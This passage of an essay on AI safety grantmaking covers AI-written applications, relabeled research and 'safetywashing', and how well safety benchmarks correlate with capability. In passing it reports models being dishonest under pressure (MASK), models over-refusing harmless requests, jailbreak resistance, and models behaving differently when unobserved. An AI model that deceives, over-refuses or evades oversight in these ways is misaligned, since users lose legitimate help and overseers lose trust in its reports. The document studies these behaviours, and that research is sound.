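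Promotional words made up 1.1% of the words in applications that asked the foundation for the most money, compared with 0.9% in those that asked for the least. The youngest applicants used about 50% more of these words than the oldest. People may promote their work more when they have more to gain or a shorter record to rely on, which would explain both patterns, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test this.

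None of these studies measures honesty. A project described as "novel" may really be novel, and Peng, Qiu and colleagues found some evidence that such words are accurate in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (2024). In Novo Nordisk Foundation proposals, applicants who used more of them also tended to cite more unusual combinations of earlier work, a common measure of novelty. Words also lose meaning through frequent use, and by 2020 "novel" appeared in 36% of NIH summaries, where it may have meant little more than "new." To detect exaggeration, researchers would have to compare what applicants promised with what they privately expected, or at least with what they achieved.

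The studies also provide little evidence about light vetting, because all three science funders review proposals carefully. Promotional language became more common at NIH despite expert review. Whether it spreads faster under light vetting is unknown.

### When AI writes the proposal

AI makes it easier for applicants to exaggerate because they no longer need to write the grand story themselves. A commenter on Elizabeth's post in 2023 had used ChatGPT to write the mission statement for a database website, which they had found harder than building the site. Elizabeth worried that this would become common, since a language model can make a plan look well thought out when nobody has thought it through.

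AI also makes applying cheaper. In the invented fund from earlier, the 2,000 people with weak projects stayed away under careful review because their small chance of a grant wasn't worth the $1,000 cost of applying. If AI cuts that cost to $100, they all apply, and the fund gets 2,100 applications instead of 100.

If review stayed as accurate, the fund would still reject nearly all the weak projects. But AI can also make a weak proposal read like a strong one. The last column below shows what happens if this raises a weak project's chance of approval from 1% to 5%.

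| Careful review | Applying costs $1,000 | Applying costs $100 | Applying costs $100 and weak proposals read better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 100 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Strong projects funded | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Weak projects funded | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Total cost | $3M | $4M | $8M |

One person can also send several proposals. If each of the 2,000 people with weak projects sent five, the fund would have 10,000 weak applications to read.

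Twelve research funders in six countries received 17% more applications in 2024 than in 2022, and 57% more in 2025 than in 2022, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* If both figures cover the same funders, applications rose by about a third in 2025 alone. Growth since 2022 ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Early figures for 2026 suggest even faster growth, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*.

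The applications also looked better. In 2025, 5% fell short of the quality threshold, down from 20% in 2018, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). If the ideas haven't improved as much as the writing, reviewers now find it harder to tell good projects from bad ones. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who led the analysis, think AI caused a significant part of the growth in applications but say they can't yet pinpoint its effect. The quality figures start four years before ChatGPT's release, so some of the improvement may have other causes.

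Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, looked for signs of AI use in 5,700 confidential proposals from two US universities and 131,000 public award summaries, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). To estimate how much of a summary AI had written or revised, they compared its wording with human-written summaries from 2021 and with versions of those summaries that a language model had rewritten. Signs of AI use rose sharply from 2023. Many applicants showed almost none, while another group clustered around having them in 10% to 15% of sentences.

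At NIH, proposals with high AI involvement were about four percentage points more likely to win funding than those with low involvement. There was no clear difference at the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Qian and colleagues compared each researcher's proposals with each other, so the result doesn't simply reflect better scientists using more AI. But researchers might have used AI more on their most promising proposals, and Qian and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the success.

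At both agencies, proposals with more AI involvement were more like projects the agency had recently funded. Style doesn't seem to be the only reason, because rewriting old summaries with a language model barely changed how distinctive they were. Qian suggests in Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) that NIH reviewers may favor safe, practical projects and that AI helps applicants fit that pattern. If AI has the same effect in AI safety, funders who hoped light vetting would bring unusual projects will receive more proposals that resemble their past grants, whether or not the projects are good.

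AI safety funders don't seem to have published figures on machine-written applications. SFF received more than twice as many applications in 2024 as in 2021, but the field also grew a great deal in those years. AI may add fewer applicants at funds with light vetting than at science agencies, because a 15-minute form never deterred many people. The bigger change may be that applicants no longer need their own idea, because AI agents can propose one based on a funder's criteria and past grants.

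### Bans and caps

In July 2025 NIH announced that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work, and that it would limit how many applications a researcher could submit. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) explains that some researchers had been sending far more than usual, possibly with the help of AI, and that this put an unfair strain on reviewers. According to Ohio State University, the limit since September 25, 2025 has been six applications per lead researcher per calendar year, excluding training and conference grants. NSF allows AI but encourages applicants to disclose it.

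Rees and Wilsdon call bans on AI "impossible to enforce." Universities can require researchers to certify that AI did not substantially develop an application, as the University of California, San Francisco does, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. NIH can investigate misuse such as invented citations and may end a grant over it. But an honest researcher who writes without AI spends more time on a less polished application while others quietly use it, and is at a disadvantage much like the applicant who asked for $40,000 when everyone else asked for $50,000.

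A cap is easier to enforce because the funder only has to count applications. In the invented fund, a limit of one application per person would prevent the 10,000 weak proposals, but 2,000 would still arrive because the cap doesn't affect people who apply only once. A small fund could adopt a cap at almost no cost, though applicants might evade it by applying under a colleague's name.

### Judging people instead of prose

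Rees and Wilsdon want funders to pay less attention to the written proposal and more to the lead researcher, the team, and their past and current work. They suggest that funders use AI to build a profile of each candidate and shortlist those whose record matches their claims. They warn that this could concentrate money on already successful researchers and harm early-career researchers and those at less prestigious institutions.

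That risk is greater in AI safety, where many small grants are meant to help people enter the field. A student asking for $20,000 to try six months of research may have no publications to check. A funder could learn something about a newcomer from a small piece of finished work, such as the drafts and prototypes the Future Fund preferred, but such work is weaker evidence than it was in 2022 because AI can now produce much of it.

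In 2024, Zvi already relied more on people and track records than on what applicants wrote. He was most confident when someone he trusted was on the project or vouched for it, or when he could verify a big accomplishment himself. He admitted that this favored insiders over outsiders, and said he had tried to correct for this, but probably not enough. As proposals become easier to write, funders have more reason to rely on personal recommendations, and a capable stranger has less chance of winning a grant with a good application.

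## Existing research relabeled as safety

AI can rewrite a proposal in minutes, so a researcher can tailor one project to several funders. Suppose a computer scientist has spent five years helping image classifiers cope with blurry photographs. When a new AI safety program opens, the scientist applies with the same experiments, now described as research on "the robustness of advanced AI." This is relabeling, or describing unchanged research in the funder's vocabulary. If the scientist instead dropped the photographs and began testing whether AI models behave differently when nobody is watching, that would be redirection, or changing the research because of the funding.

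A safety funder wants redirection because it adds safety research that wouldn't otherwise exist. If the photograph project would have gone ahead anyway, funding it under a safety label adds nothing. A grant does add safety research if the existing work already bears on safety and the money pays for more of it. Relabeling can also be honest, since blurry photographs have something to do with reliability and the computer scientist may believe the work counts.

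### The researcher's choice

Suppose a grant is worth $200,000 to a researcher. Redirecting would cost $60,000, mostly in time spent learning a new subject, and relabeling would cost $2,000 in time spent rewriting. If the funder always accepts a redirected project, redirecting gains the researcher $140,000. Relabeling gains $198,000 if nobody notices and loses $2,000 if a reviewer does. Redirecting is the better choice when

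chance of detection × grant > cost of redirecting − cost of relabeling.

Here the right-hand side is $58,000, so the chance of detection has to exceed 29%. This threshold depends heavily on the grant's size and the applicant.

| Applicant | Grant | Cost of redirecting | Detection needed for redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established researcher | $200,000 | $60,000 | Above 29% |
| Same researcher, large grant | $1,000,000 | $60,000 | Above 5.8% |
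| Same researcher, small grant | $50,000 | $60,000 | None is enough |
| Student with little to give up | $20,000 | $5,000 | Above 15% |

The researcher in the third row would lose more by switching to safety research than the grant is worth. Strict review could stop this researcher from applying but couldn't get them to do safety research. A fund that makes small grants is therefore more likely to redirect students than professors.

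Reviewers also reject some genuine safety projects. Suppose they reject 40% of relabeled projects and 20% of redirected ones, and the researcher changes direction only after winning. Redirecting is then worth $112,000 on average, an 80% chance of gaining $140,000. Relabeling is worth $118,000, a 60% chance of $200,000 minus $2,000 for the rewriting. The researcher relabels even though reviewers catch well over 29% of relabeled projects. So a funder has to distinguish the two kinds of project, since rejecting more of both won't help.

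### What it costs to move a scientist

The $60,000 is invented, and for some scientists the real figure is far higher. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated it from calls in which NIH set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as pediatric brain tumors. An algorithm scored how similar each scientist's earlier publications were to the call. Myers looked at how the decision to apply varied with the money available and with how far a scientist would have had to change direction, and inferred how much money would make up for a given change.

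*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that scientists mostly applied to grant calls that matched their existing work. Similarity in the top 1% affected whether they applied roughly 100 times as much as similarity at the 80th percentile did. The amount of money mattered much less.

Myers found that it took a fourfold increase in expected funding to shift a scientist's research topic by a small amount, one standard deviation. An early version of the paper put this at an extra $1 million a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). In Myers's example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, one standard deviation is about the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

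Myers (2019) reports in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* that scientists would want roughly $4 million to change their work by 30%, which is more than any of NIH's common grants pays. Changes of that size are still common, so scientists presumably often make them for reasons other than money.

Myers also checked whether winners did different research, comparing scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

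Redirecting researchers probably costs much less in AI safety. A piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas a machine learning researcher can usually change topics and keep the same computers. NIH staff also told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps in neglected areas, which scientists may be unusually reluctant to enter. But the algorithm compares the words and topics in documents, so a scientist who merely adopted the call's vocabulary could appear to have changed topics, which would make redirection look cheaper than it is.

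Myers was surprised that almost no major science funder pays scientists just to change focus. AI safety funders sometimes do. According to Beckstead and colleagues, the FTX Future Fund's regrantors had made more than 30 grants of $1,450 to $175,000 for developing skills or changing careers by mid-2022. Such grants make it easier for researchers to change focus, so they are less tempted to relabel their existing work, even without extra review.

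### How researchers adapt to funders

Interviews give a better idea of what researchers do when funders favor certain topics. In *The art of getting funded*, Laudel (2006) interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, where shrinking budgets had made outside grants more important. The physicists had strategies for choosing funders and for adapting their research to them, which differed between the two countries and between top scientists and the rest. Adapting the research affected its quality and originality, so a funder can't assume that redirected work is as good as the work it replaces.

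Researchers can respond to funding conditions without changing their topic. *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel, 2023) sorts their responses into changing the funding environment, finding money, deciding how to use it, and adapting the content of the research, and only the last of these redirects the work. Morris and Rip (2006), in *Scientists' coping strategies in an evolving research system*, likewise found that life scientists in the UK used their own strategies and compromises to soften the effects of government policy.

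In *Governing Science*, Gläser and Laudel (2016) reviewed the literature on targeted funding and concluded that it produces both "window dressing" and more research on the intended topics. They found little evidence on how much of each to expect. One study they describe compared how Canadian and Dutch scientists responded to national research programs in the 1990s. The Canadians tended to use the new money to continue their existing research, while the Dutch used it to expand their fields in line with the government's priorities.

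The study attributed the difference partly to spare money. Dutch researchers had lump-sum funding for their existing work, so they could use the program money for something new, while Canadian researchers needed the program money to replace other funding. If the same holds in AI safety, researchers who depend on short grants will relabel more than those with a secure salary, even if they care just as much about safety.

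### Labels in other fields

Nanotechnology is a well-known example of a fashionable label. The term originally suggested machines built atom by atom. Mark Ratner, who wrote an introduction to the subject, complained in *"Nano" a Gigantic Label* (2003) that scientists were doing small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science and calling it nanotechnology. This is one expert's impression, not a measurement. In Soft Machines' *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, someone asks the writer what would happen if using the word "nano" guaranteed that a grant application would be rejected. The writer's first reaction is that nothing would change.

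Something like that experiment has since happened at NIH with the vocabulary of equity and diversity. In *Still funded, no longer counted*, Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026) tracked 235 terms that NIH later adopted for screening applications. The share of new awards containing at least one of them rose from 6.4% in fiscal year 2015 to 15.8% in 2024. The increase was about as large among awards to the same lead researchers, and the vocabulary also spread at NSF. Xie and colleagues think many of the terms reflect when a proposal was written more than the kind of research in it, though some describe real aims.

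In March 2025, NIH told its staff to have diversity-related language removed from awards that didn't support diversity activities. Of the 5,461 continuing awards that contained a listed term in fiscal year 2024, 40% contained none in 2025. A year earlier, 4 of 5,242 had lost all their listed terms.

NIH's software assigns projects to spending categories based on their text. Among continuing projects in the category for racial and ethnic minority health, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in it. Only 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population stayed, although NIH kept funding them. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had dropped such names and found that 49 had recast their aims concerning the population.

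Xie and colleagues can't tell from the edited text whether the research changed too, though trials still listed as active suggest that some of the projects continued. NIH asked for the edits, so the researchers weren't deceiving their funder. But the edits show that wording can change a lot in a year without any loss of funding, and that a funder can badly misread its own grants by counting words. An AI safety funder that measured its influence by how many proposals mention "alignment" could overestimate that influence, because applicants can add the word without changing their research.

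Economists faced pressure over similar words. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examines 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. After the press published a list of words the US government was flagging, economists at universities that relied heavily on federal money became 2.5 percentage points less likely to use those words in connection with gender, race or the environment, compared with economists at less dependent US universities. The decline also appeared in papers that didn't acknowledge federal funding.

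About half of it came from papers whose main question concerned those topics. This suggests that some economists dropped questions as well as words. But Rohner and colleagues identified these papers partly by the flagged words, so they could have missed papers that asked the same questions in safer language.

### Shoehorned and familiar projects

There is much less evidence about relabeling in AI safety. In 2022 Beckstead and colleagues at the Future Fund wrote that many applications to their open call seemed "relatively shoehorned into our areas of interest." They don't give a number or examples, and the remark covers all of the fund's areas, not only AI safety. It also includes only the attempts that reviewers noticed.

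The same call showed some signs of redirecting research. The staff thought their published list of project ideas had strongly influenced a few of the projects they funded, including a survey of academic experts in different fields. They also gave Lionel Levine of Cornell University's mathematics department $1.5 million to work with students and collaborators on the theory of alignment. This looks like a mathematician changing direction, but confirming it would require comparing the group's research before and after the grant.

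Linch described a more specific case from the LTFF. An academic asked for money for a promising-sounding project on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction and similar catastrophes. None of the fund's managers knew the academic's field, so Linch asked around and found a respected scientist in a neighboring field, who said the supposedly new line of research was common in the academic's subfield.

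Relabeling is easiest in the unfamiliar fields that light vetting is supposed to open up, and this case shows why. The fund's managers had to find an outsider to judge this research, though they could judge more familiar alignment research themselves.

The project may still have been useful despite the scientist's answer, since common research can help with safety and perhaps nobody had applied it to AI before. But the answer undermines the academic's claim to be adding something new, and if other funders already pay for such work, a safety grant would probably add little.

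### Which labels pay

Labeling research as safety helps a researcher only if a funder pays for work with that label. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave more than three times as much to AI safety as Longview, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and Manifund combined. Researchers who depend on this money have good reason to learn what Coefficient Giving likes to fund.

Concentrating funding on AI can lead honest applicants to relabel their research. Suppose someone who studies supervolcanoes can get $200,000 from a fund for natural disasters. They gain nothing by pretending to work on AI. If that fund closes and AI funders detect only 10% of relabeled projects, pretending is worth $178,000 on average, compared with $140,000 for actually switching to AI work and nothing for carrying on as before.

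Researchers who study other catastrophes may also be relabeling their work as AI safety. On its website, the LTFF welcomed proposals on risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. An applicant noticed that the fund's recent grants seemed to include none on catastrophic risks other than AI and biology, and asked it to warn people so they wouldn't waste time applying. The fund confirmed that such grants were rare but didn't want to rule them out. Its successor is called the Transformative AI Fund. In 2022, the Future Fund had given $30 million to work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophe and $20 million to AI, so applicants had less reason to label their work as AI safety.

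Advocacy is also legally harder to fund because Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main backer, is a private foundation. It can't pay for political campaigns, and the law tightly restricts its support for lobbying. Benjamin Todd reported in January 2025 that Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, and groups linked to the rationalist community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A group that loses its main funder can look for other donors, shrink, or describe its work as something the funder still supports.

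MIRI was long known for theoretical alignment research, but Good Ventures' decision was about a community, not about theory. Levine's grant shows that theorists could get money from a large funder. If the dominant funder came to prefer experiments on current models, though, theorists would have a reason to add an experiment their research didn't need.

The Dutch case suggests that researchers who don't adapt might see their fields disappear. Dutch researchers later lost the spare money that had let them pursue new priorities alongside their old work. Gläser and Laudel cite a 2014 study showing that national priorities could then eliminate fields that fell outside them. A private funder could unintentionally have the same effect in AI safety, especially where universities and governments don't pay for the work.

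One advantage of a dominant funder is that the same staff see an applicant's proposals year after year and may notice when only the wording changes. But they also miss the same things every time. Coefficient Giving has encouraged other donors to make independent choices, and estimates that the grants it recommends to them are typically two to five times as cost-effective as its own marginal AI safety grants. By that estimate, some of the best work falls outside what the main funder can easily support.

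### When relabeling might help

The computer scientist with the blurry photographs might be worth funding anyway. The grant could bring an experienced researcher to safety workshops, where they would meet people working on different problems and perhaps take one up. Vague labels can also be useful while a field is young. Gläser and Laudel note that "umbrella terms" help scientists win support for work that nobody can yet describe precisely.

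Older research may already be useful for safety, and a funder can look for it openly. One of the Future Fund's regrants paid $30,000 for three prizes at a 2022 computer vision conference. The prizes were for papers on how AI systems cope with inputs designed to fool them, with preference for those most relevant to long-term threats. Researchers in an established field could win by showing that their work mattered, without claiming to have changed direction.

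Targeted grants may also attract unusually good people. Myers found that more productive scientists pursued NIH's targeted grants, and their productivity may have more than offset the extra cost of steering research. This supports targeted calls in general, but it doesn't show that people who relabel their existing research do useful work.

Funding relabelers in the hope that they move into safety is also expensive. If a fund gives ten of them $200,000 each and two later move, it has paid $1 million per researcher gained. The same $2 million could have covered the $60,000 cost of switching for 33 people. Even if only a quarter of them switched, the fund would have gained about eight researchers. The case for funding relabelers is stronger when the fund can't tell who is willing to switch, or when the relabeled work has some value for safety.

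### Telling the cases apart

A funder can't identify relabeling from the proposal alone, because applicants change their wording whether or not they change their research. The funder would need to follow what the researcher does during the grant and for some years afterward.

| | Proposal | Work during the grant | Work several years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeling | Safety vocabulary | As before | As before |
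| Relabeling that leads to redirection | Safety vocabulary | As before | Safety |
| Temporary redirection | Safety vocabulary | Safety | As before |
| Lasting redirection | Safety vocabulary | Safety | Safety |

The last column should cover at least five years, since the changes Myers measured had faded by then. A funder that checked only the final report would confuse the two kinds of redirection.

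Papers written for the funder may repeat the proposal's vocabulary, so records made for another purpose are the most useful for checking whether the research changed. Xie and colleagues compared award summaries with clinical trials' enrollment and eligibility rules. In AI research, the equivalents would be code, datasets and experiment logs. If the computer scientist's code still trains the same classifiers on the same photographs, a new introduction to the paper is weak evidence of a change. Reviewers could also compare descriptions of the work from before and after the grant without knowing which came first.

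Even researchers who really change topic might have done so without the money, since many have become interested in AI safety on their own. A commenter on the Future Fund's 2022 update suggested waiting a few years and then comparing projects just above the funding cutoff with projects just below it. If the rejected applicants moved into safety at the same rate as the funded ones, the grants didn't cause the change. If the rejected applicants carried out their projects with other funding, the fund was paying for research that would have happened anyway.

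## Capabilities work proposed as safety

A fund that pays for the blurry-photograph project under a safety label probably loses only money. A grant for capabilities research, which aims to make AI better at tasks such as reasoning or writing code, could do harm by bringing dangerous systems closer. Safetywashing means presenting work that mainly makes AI more capable as work that makes it safer. Experienced reviewers can struggle to recognize it, and a funder who decides within an hour is even less likely to notice it.

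### One project, two descriptions

Suppose a team wants to train a model to check each step of another model's mathematical proofs. The safety case is that people will soon need help judging the work of advanced AI. But developers could also use the checker's feedback to train a model that is better at mathematics. The code, data and experiments are the same either way, so a reviewer can't tell from a description of the methods which effect will be larger.

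Safety and usefulness also overlap in the finished system. A model that understands what its user wants is easier to direct and a better product. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) points out that people prefer intelligent assistants, so training a model to give answers people like partly means making it more intelligent. A more intelligent model may cause fewer accidents but do more damage if someone misuses it.

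Even research that only studies AI can have this problem. *Expert Survey* (2025) covers work on predicting when new AI capabilities will emerge, which philanthropists have funded so that safety measures can be ready in time. One respondent worried that the work would also help advance dual-use capabilities, which could offset the safety benefit.

Applicants can usually find a plausible argument for their project. Ren and colleagues list common arguments for and against several research areas, including robustness to inputs designed to fool AI. Supporters of this research argue that such inputs exploit rare weaknesses that general progress won't fix, while skeptics argue that a truly intelligent system wouldn't fall for them. Both arguments sound reasonable, and the researchers' measurements supported each one for some kinds of attack. More capable models were better at resisting older attacks,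 such as altered wording, but no better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules.

### Where the word came from

*Safetywashing* (Scholl, July 1, 2022) proposed the term "safetywashing" by analogy with greenwashing. Scholl's example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron, which spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on advertisements featuring it. The AI example was a new company that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence." Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but knew only what was on the company's website.

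Several people probably coined the word "safety-washing" independently. Scholl had searched for it and found few earlier uses, but a commenter remembered hearing it often in 2018, mostly on Twitter, while working on AI ethics. *Beware safety-washing* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum a few months after Scholl's post, and its author had written a draft before noticing that post.

Safetywashing doesn't require dishonesty, so a funder who tests applicants for sincerity won't catch every case. One commenter on Scholl's post had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, and admitted choosing something that looked like a contribution to safety without a good idea of how it would help. The commenter thought most people they had met in the field were making similar mistakes. Scholl replied that people often wrongly conclude that capabilities work will help with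 safety because their organization's leaders talk about safety.

The greenwashing analogy also has a weakness. Anyone can check a company's carbon emissions, but a commenter on the second post pointed out that nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to say objectively that a company's approach is wrong.

### Measuring the overlap

Ren and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure how much safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, overlap with capabilities. Their main results cover 26 chat models that anyone could download, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

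They first gave every model 12 ordinary capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale. They then combined each model's 12 scores into one using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most from model to model. That sum captured 71% of the variation among the chat models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. These capabilities scores ran from 4.85 for a large Mixtral model to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen.

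Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the order is identical, −100% if it is reversed, and near zero if the rankings are unrelated. On average, two capability tests had a correlation of 67.5%, so a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with the capabilities score may add little to an ordinary capability test. They called any correlation below 40% low.

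| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
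| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations. The Brier score had some of the highest, including a 98.5% correlation with accuracy among image models. Researchers use it to measure calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared gap between the model's stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better.

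An applicant who promised to improve calibration, as measured by the Brier score, could succeed just by training a more accurate model. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure, while another is right 90% of the time and always says 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.09 (lower is better). A measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only about 20% with accuracy among language models.

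The lowest figures, for knowledge useful in making weapons, are less surprising. That benchmark gives a better safety score to a model with less of this knowledge, so a negative correlation is almost guaranteed.

### Criticisms of the method

Commenters on the companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, objected that the correlations describe past models more than the benchmarks. Newer models are usually more capable and have often had more safety training, so the two can rise together even if capability doesn't cause safety. If developers started removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the correlation for a benchmark of that knowledge could turn from negative to positive. Someone could also make a benchmark look better by choosing models that had received extra safety training.

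One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and don't show causation, but defended them as a practical starting point for researchers and funders who want to know which problems will remain as models improve. The sample is also less varied than 26 unrelated models would be, since eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5.

Another commenter asked why the paper considered the slope as well as the correlation. A benchmark can rank models in exactly the order of their capabilities even if the best model scores only one point above the worst. One point is too small to present as a major safety advance, and a real safety technique might easily add ten. So a high correlation matters most when more capable models also score much higher.

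### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work shows that researchers can sometimes separate a safety property from capability by measuring it differently. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model under pressure will state something it doesn't believe, rather than whether it gets facts wrong. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87%) but less honest (−60%). A proposal to make models "more truthful" could mean improving accuracy or honesty, and a bigger model would help only with accuracy.

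Safety also consists of several distinct properties. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined eight safety benchmarks across 134 models. A single underlying ability explained 47% of the variation in results, and three explained 77%. How strictly a model refused requests was almost unrelated to the ability TruthfulQA measures. Models that were stricter about harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a project could raise one safety score while lowering another.

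*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability scores than with each other, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. The results held for models released before and after October 2024, which partly answers the worry that Ren and colleagues' models are out of date.

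Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Companies that release new models often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

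*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and found that small samples can mislead. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's actions is safe. With nine models, the ability to recognize harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with a general knowledge test, but with 20 models the correlation was 0.16. A score that also counted recognition of unsafe records still had a correlation of 0.71. An applicant could therefore make the same benchmark look independent of capability, or dependent on it, by choosing which models to test and how to score them.

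Another weakness of R-Judge's main score is that a program answering "unsafe" every time gets 0.69, which is better than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored.

### What a funder can use

The method assesses benchmarks, while funders have to assess proposals that have no results yet, so it is most useful when an applicant promises to improve a particular score. If the proposal is to raise TruthfulQA by ten points, a reviewer can look up the correlation in minutes and ask how much of the gain would come from using a better model. Ren and colleagues didn't cover interpretability or other areas without established benchmarks, and the method can't help with theory or field-building.

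A low correlation doesn't prove that a project will make AI safer. A team could name a jailbreak benchmark in its proposal and spend most of the grant training a stronger model. The benchmark may also have little to do with real harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 81% test only for known risks. They also note that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does.

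Work on a highly correlated benchmark can still reduce risk. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should mostly leave such problems alone, because AI companies will solve them anyway as they build better models. This is a good reason for a philanthropist to spend money elsewhere, provided the companies solve the problem before models become dangerous. If models become dangerous in two years and the companies would take four to solve the problem, a grant that speeds up the solution could be valuable.

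Successful safety research can also raise the correlation between a safety benchmark and capability. Ideally, according to the companion post, researchers would find training techniques that make safety improve along with capability. Suppose a grantee invents a jailbreak defense that works better in larger models, and every company adopts it. The most capable models will then be the hardest to jailbreak, and the jailbreak benchmark will look like a measure of capability.

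*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) bases a funding rule on the correlation. In its mathematical model, AI companies pay fees into a fund for alignment research, and part of the money leaks into capabilities. If the leak is too large, each additional payment speeds up the race more than it improves safety, so the fund should support only work with a correlation below some limit. The warning about leaks applies to any safety funder, but Kapelko treats the correlation as the share of the money that leaks, which Ren and colleagues did not measure. Their 82% figure for ETHICS describes how similarly two tests rank models, not how much of each dollar spent on machine ethics makes AI more capable.

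### The application full of buzzwords

Without a benchmark, it can be hard to tell whether proposed safety work differs from capabilities research. In one of Linch's anonymized examples from 2023, an application had many buzzwords and a few endorsements from people in the community. Linch and the other reviewers read carefully about the work and discussed it, but they still couldn't see how it differed meaningfully from other capabilities research in machine learning.

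A light review would probably have treated the vocabulary and endorsements as good signs. Ren and colleagues describe a similar shortcut, "safety by association," in which people assume research is about safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. Endorsements can show that an applicant is competent and well liked, but a competent, well-liked applicant can still be doing capabilities research.

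The reviewers concluded only that they couldn't tell the difference. The applicant may have had a good safety argument and explained it badly, or may have believed a weak one. Linch doesn't report the applicant's motive or what became of the project. A fund that refuses such applications avoids paying for disguised capabilities work, but it will also turn down some real safety projects whose value is hard to explain.

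### The $5 million for Elicit

In 2022 an FTX Future Fund regrantor recommended $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit, to build Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. It was among the largest regrants. Staff usually approved regrants within 72 hours, after screening them mainly for harm and conflicts of interest. Beckstead and colleagues made the safety case in one sentence, saying the work contributed to research on "scaling human supervision via process-based systems."

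The reasoning behind that phrase is that if developers reward an AI system only for good outcomes, it may learn to get them in ways nobody intended or can see. Some outcomes also arrive too late to be useful for training, such as whether a policy prevented a disaster 30 years later. A process-based system instead works in steps that a person can check. Asked whether a drug works, it would find the relevant studies, extract each result, judge its quality and combine the results. If such systems worked as well as opaque ones, developers would have less reason to build opaque ones.

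Elicit separated from Ought in 2023 and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It has raised venture capital and sells subscriptions to a tool that finds and summarizes scientific papers and extracts data from them.

On a favorable reading, the grant helped turn an abstract idea about supervision into a product that people use, and customers now pay for its development. Ought had spent years before the grant studying how to divide reasoning into checkable steps, so it didn't invent the safety case to please a funder.

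On an unfavorable reading, a safety funder paid for the early development of a commercial research tool. Investors later backed the tool, so they might have paid for that early work too. Better step-by-step reasoning also makes AI more capable in general. Ren and colleagues complain that researchers increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for step-by-step feedback that improves performance in mathematics. The term originally meant supervising systems too advanced for people to judge unaided.

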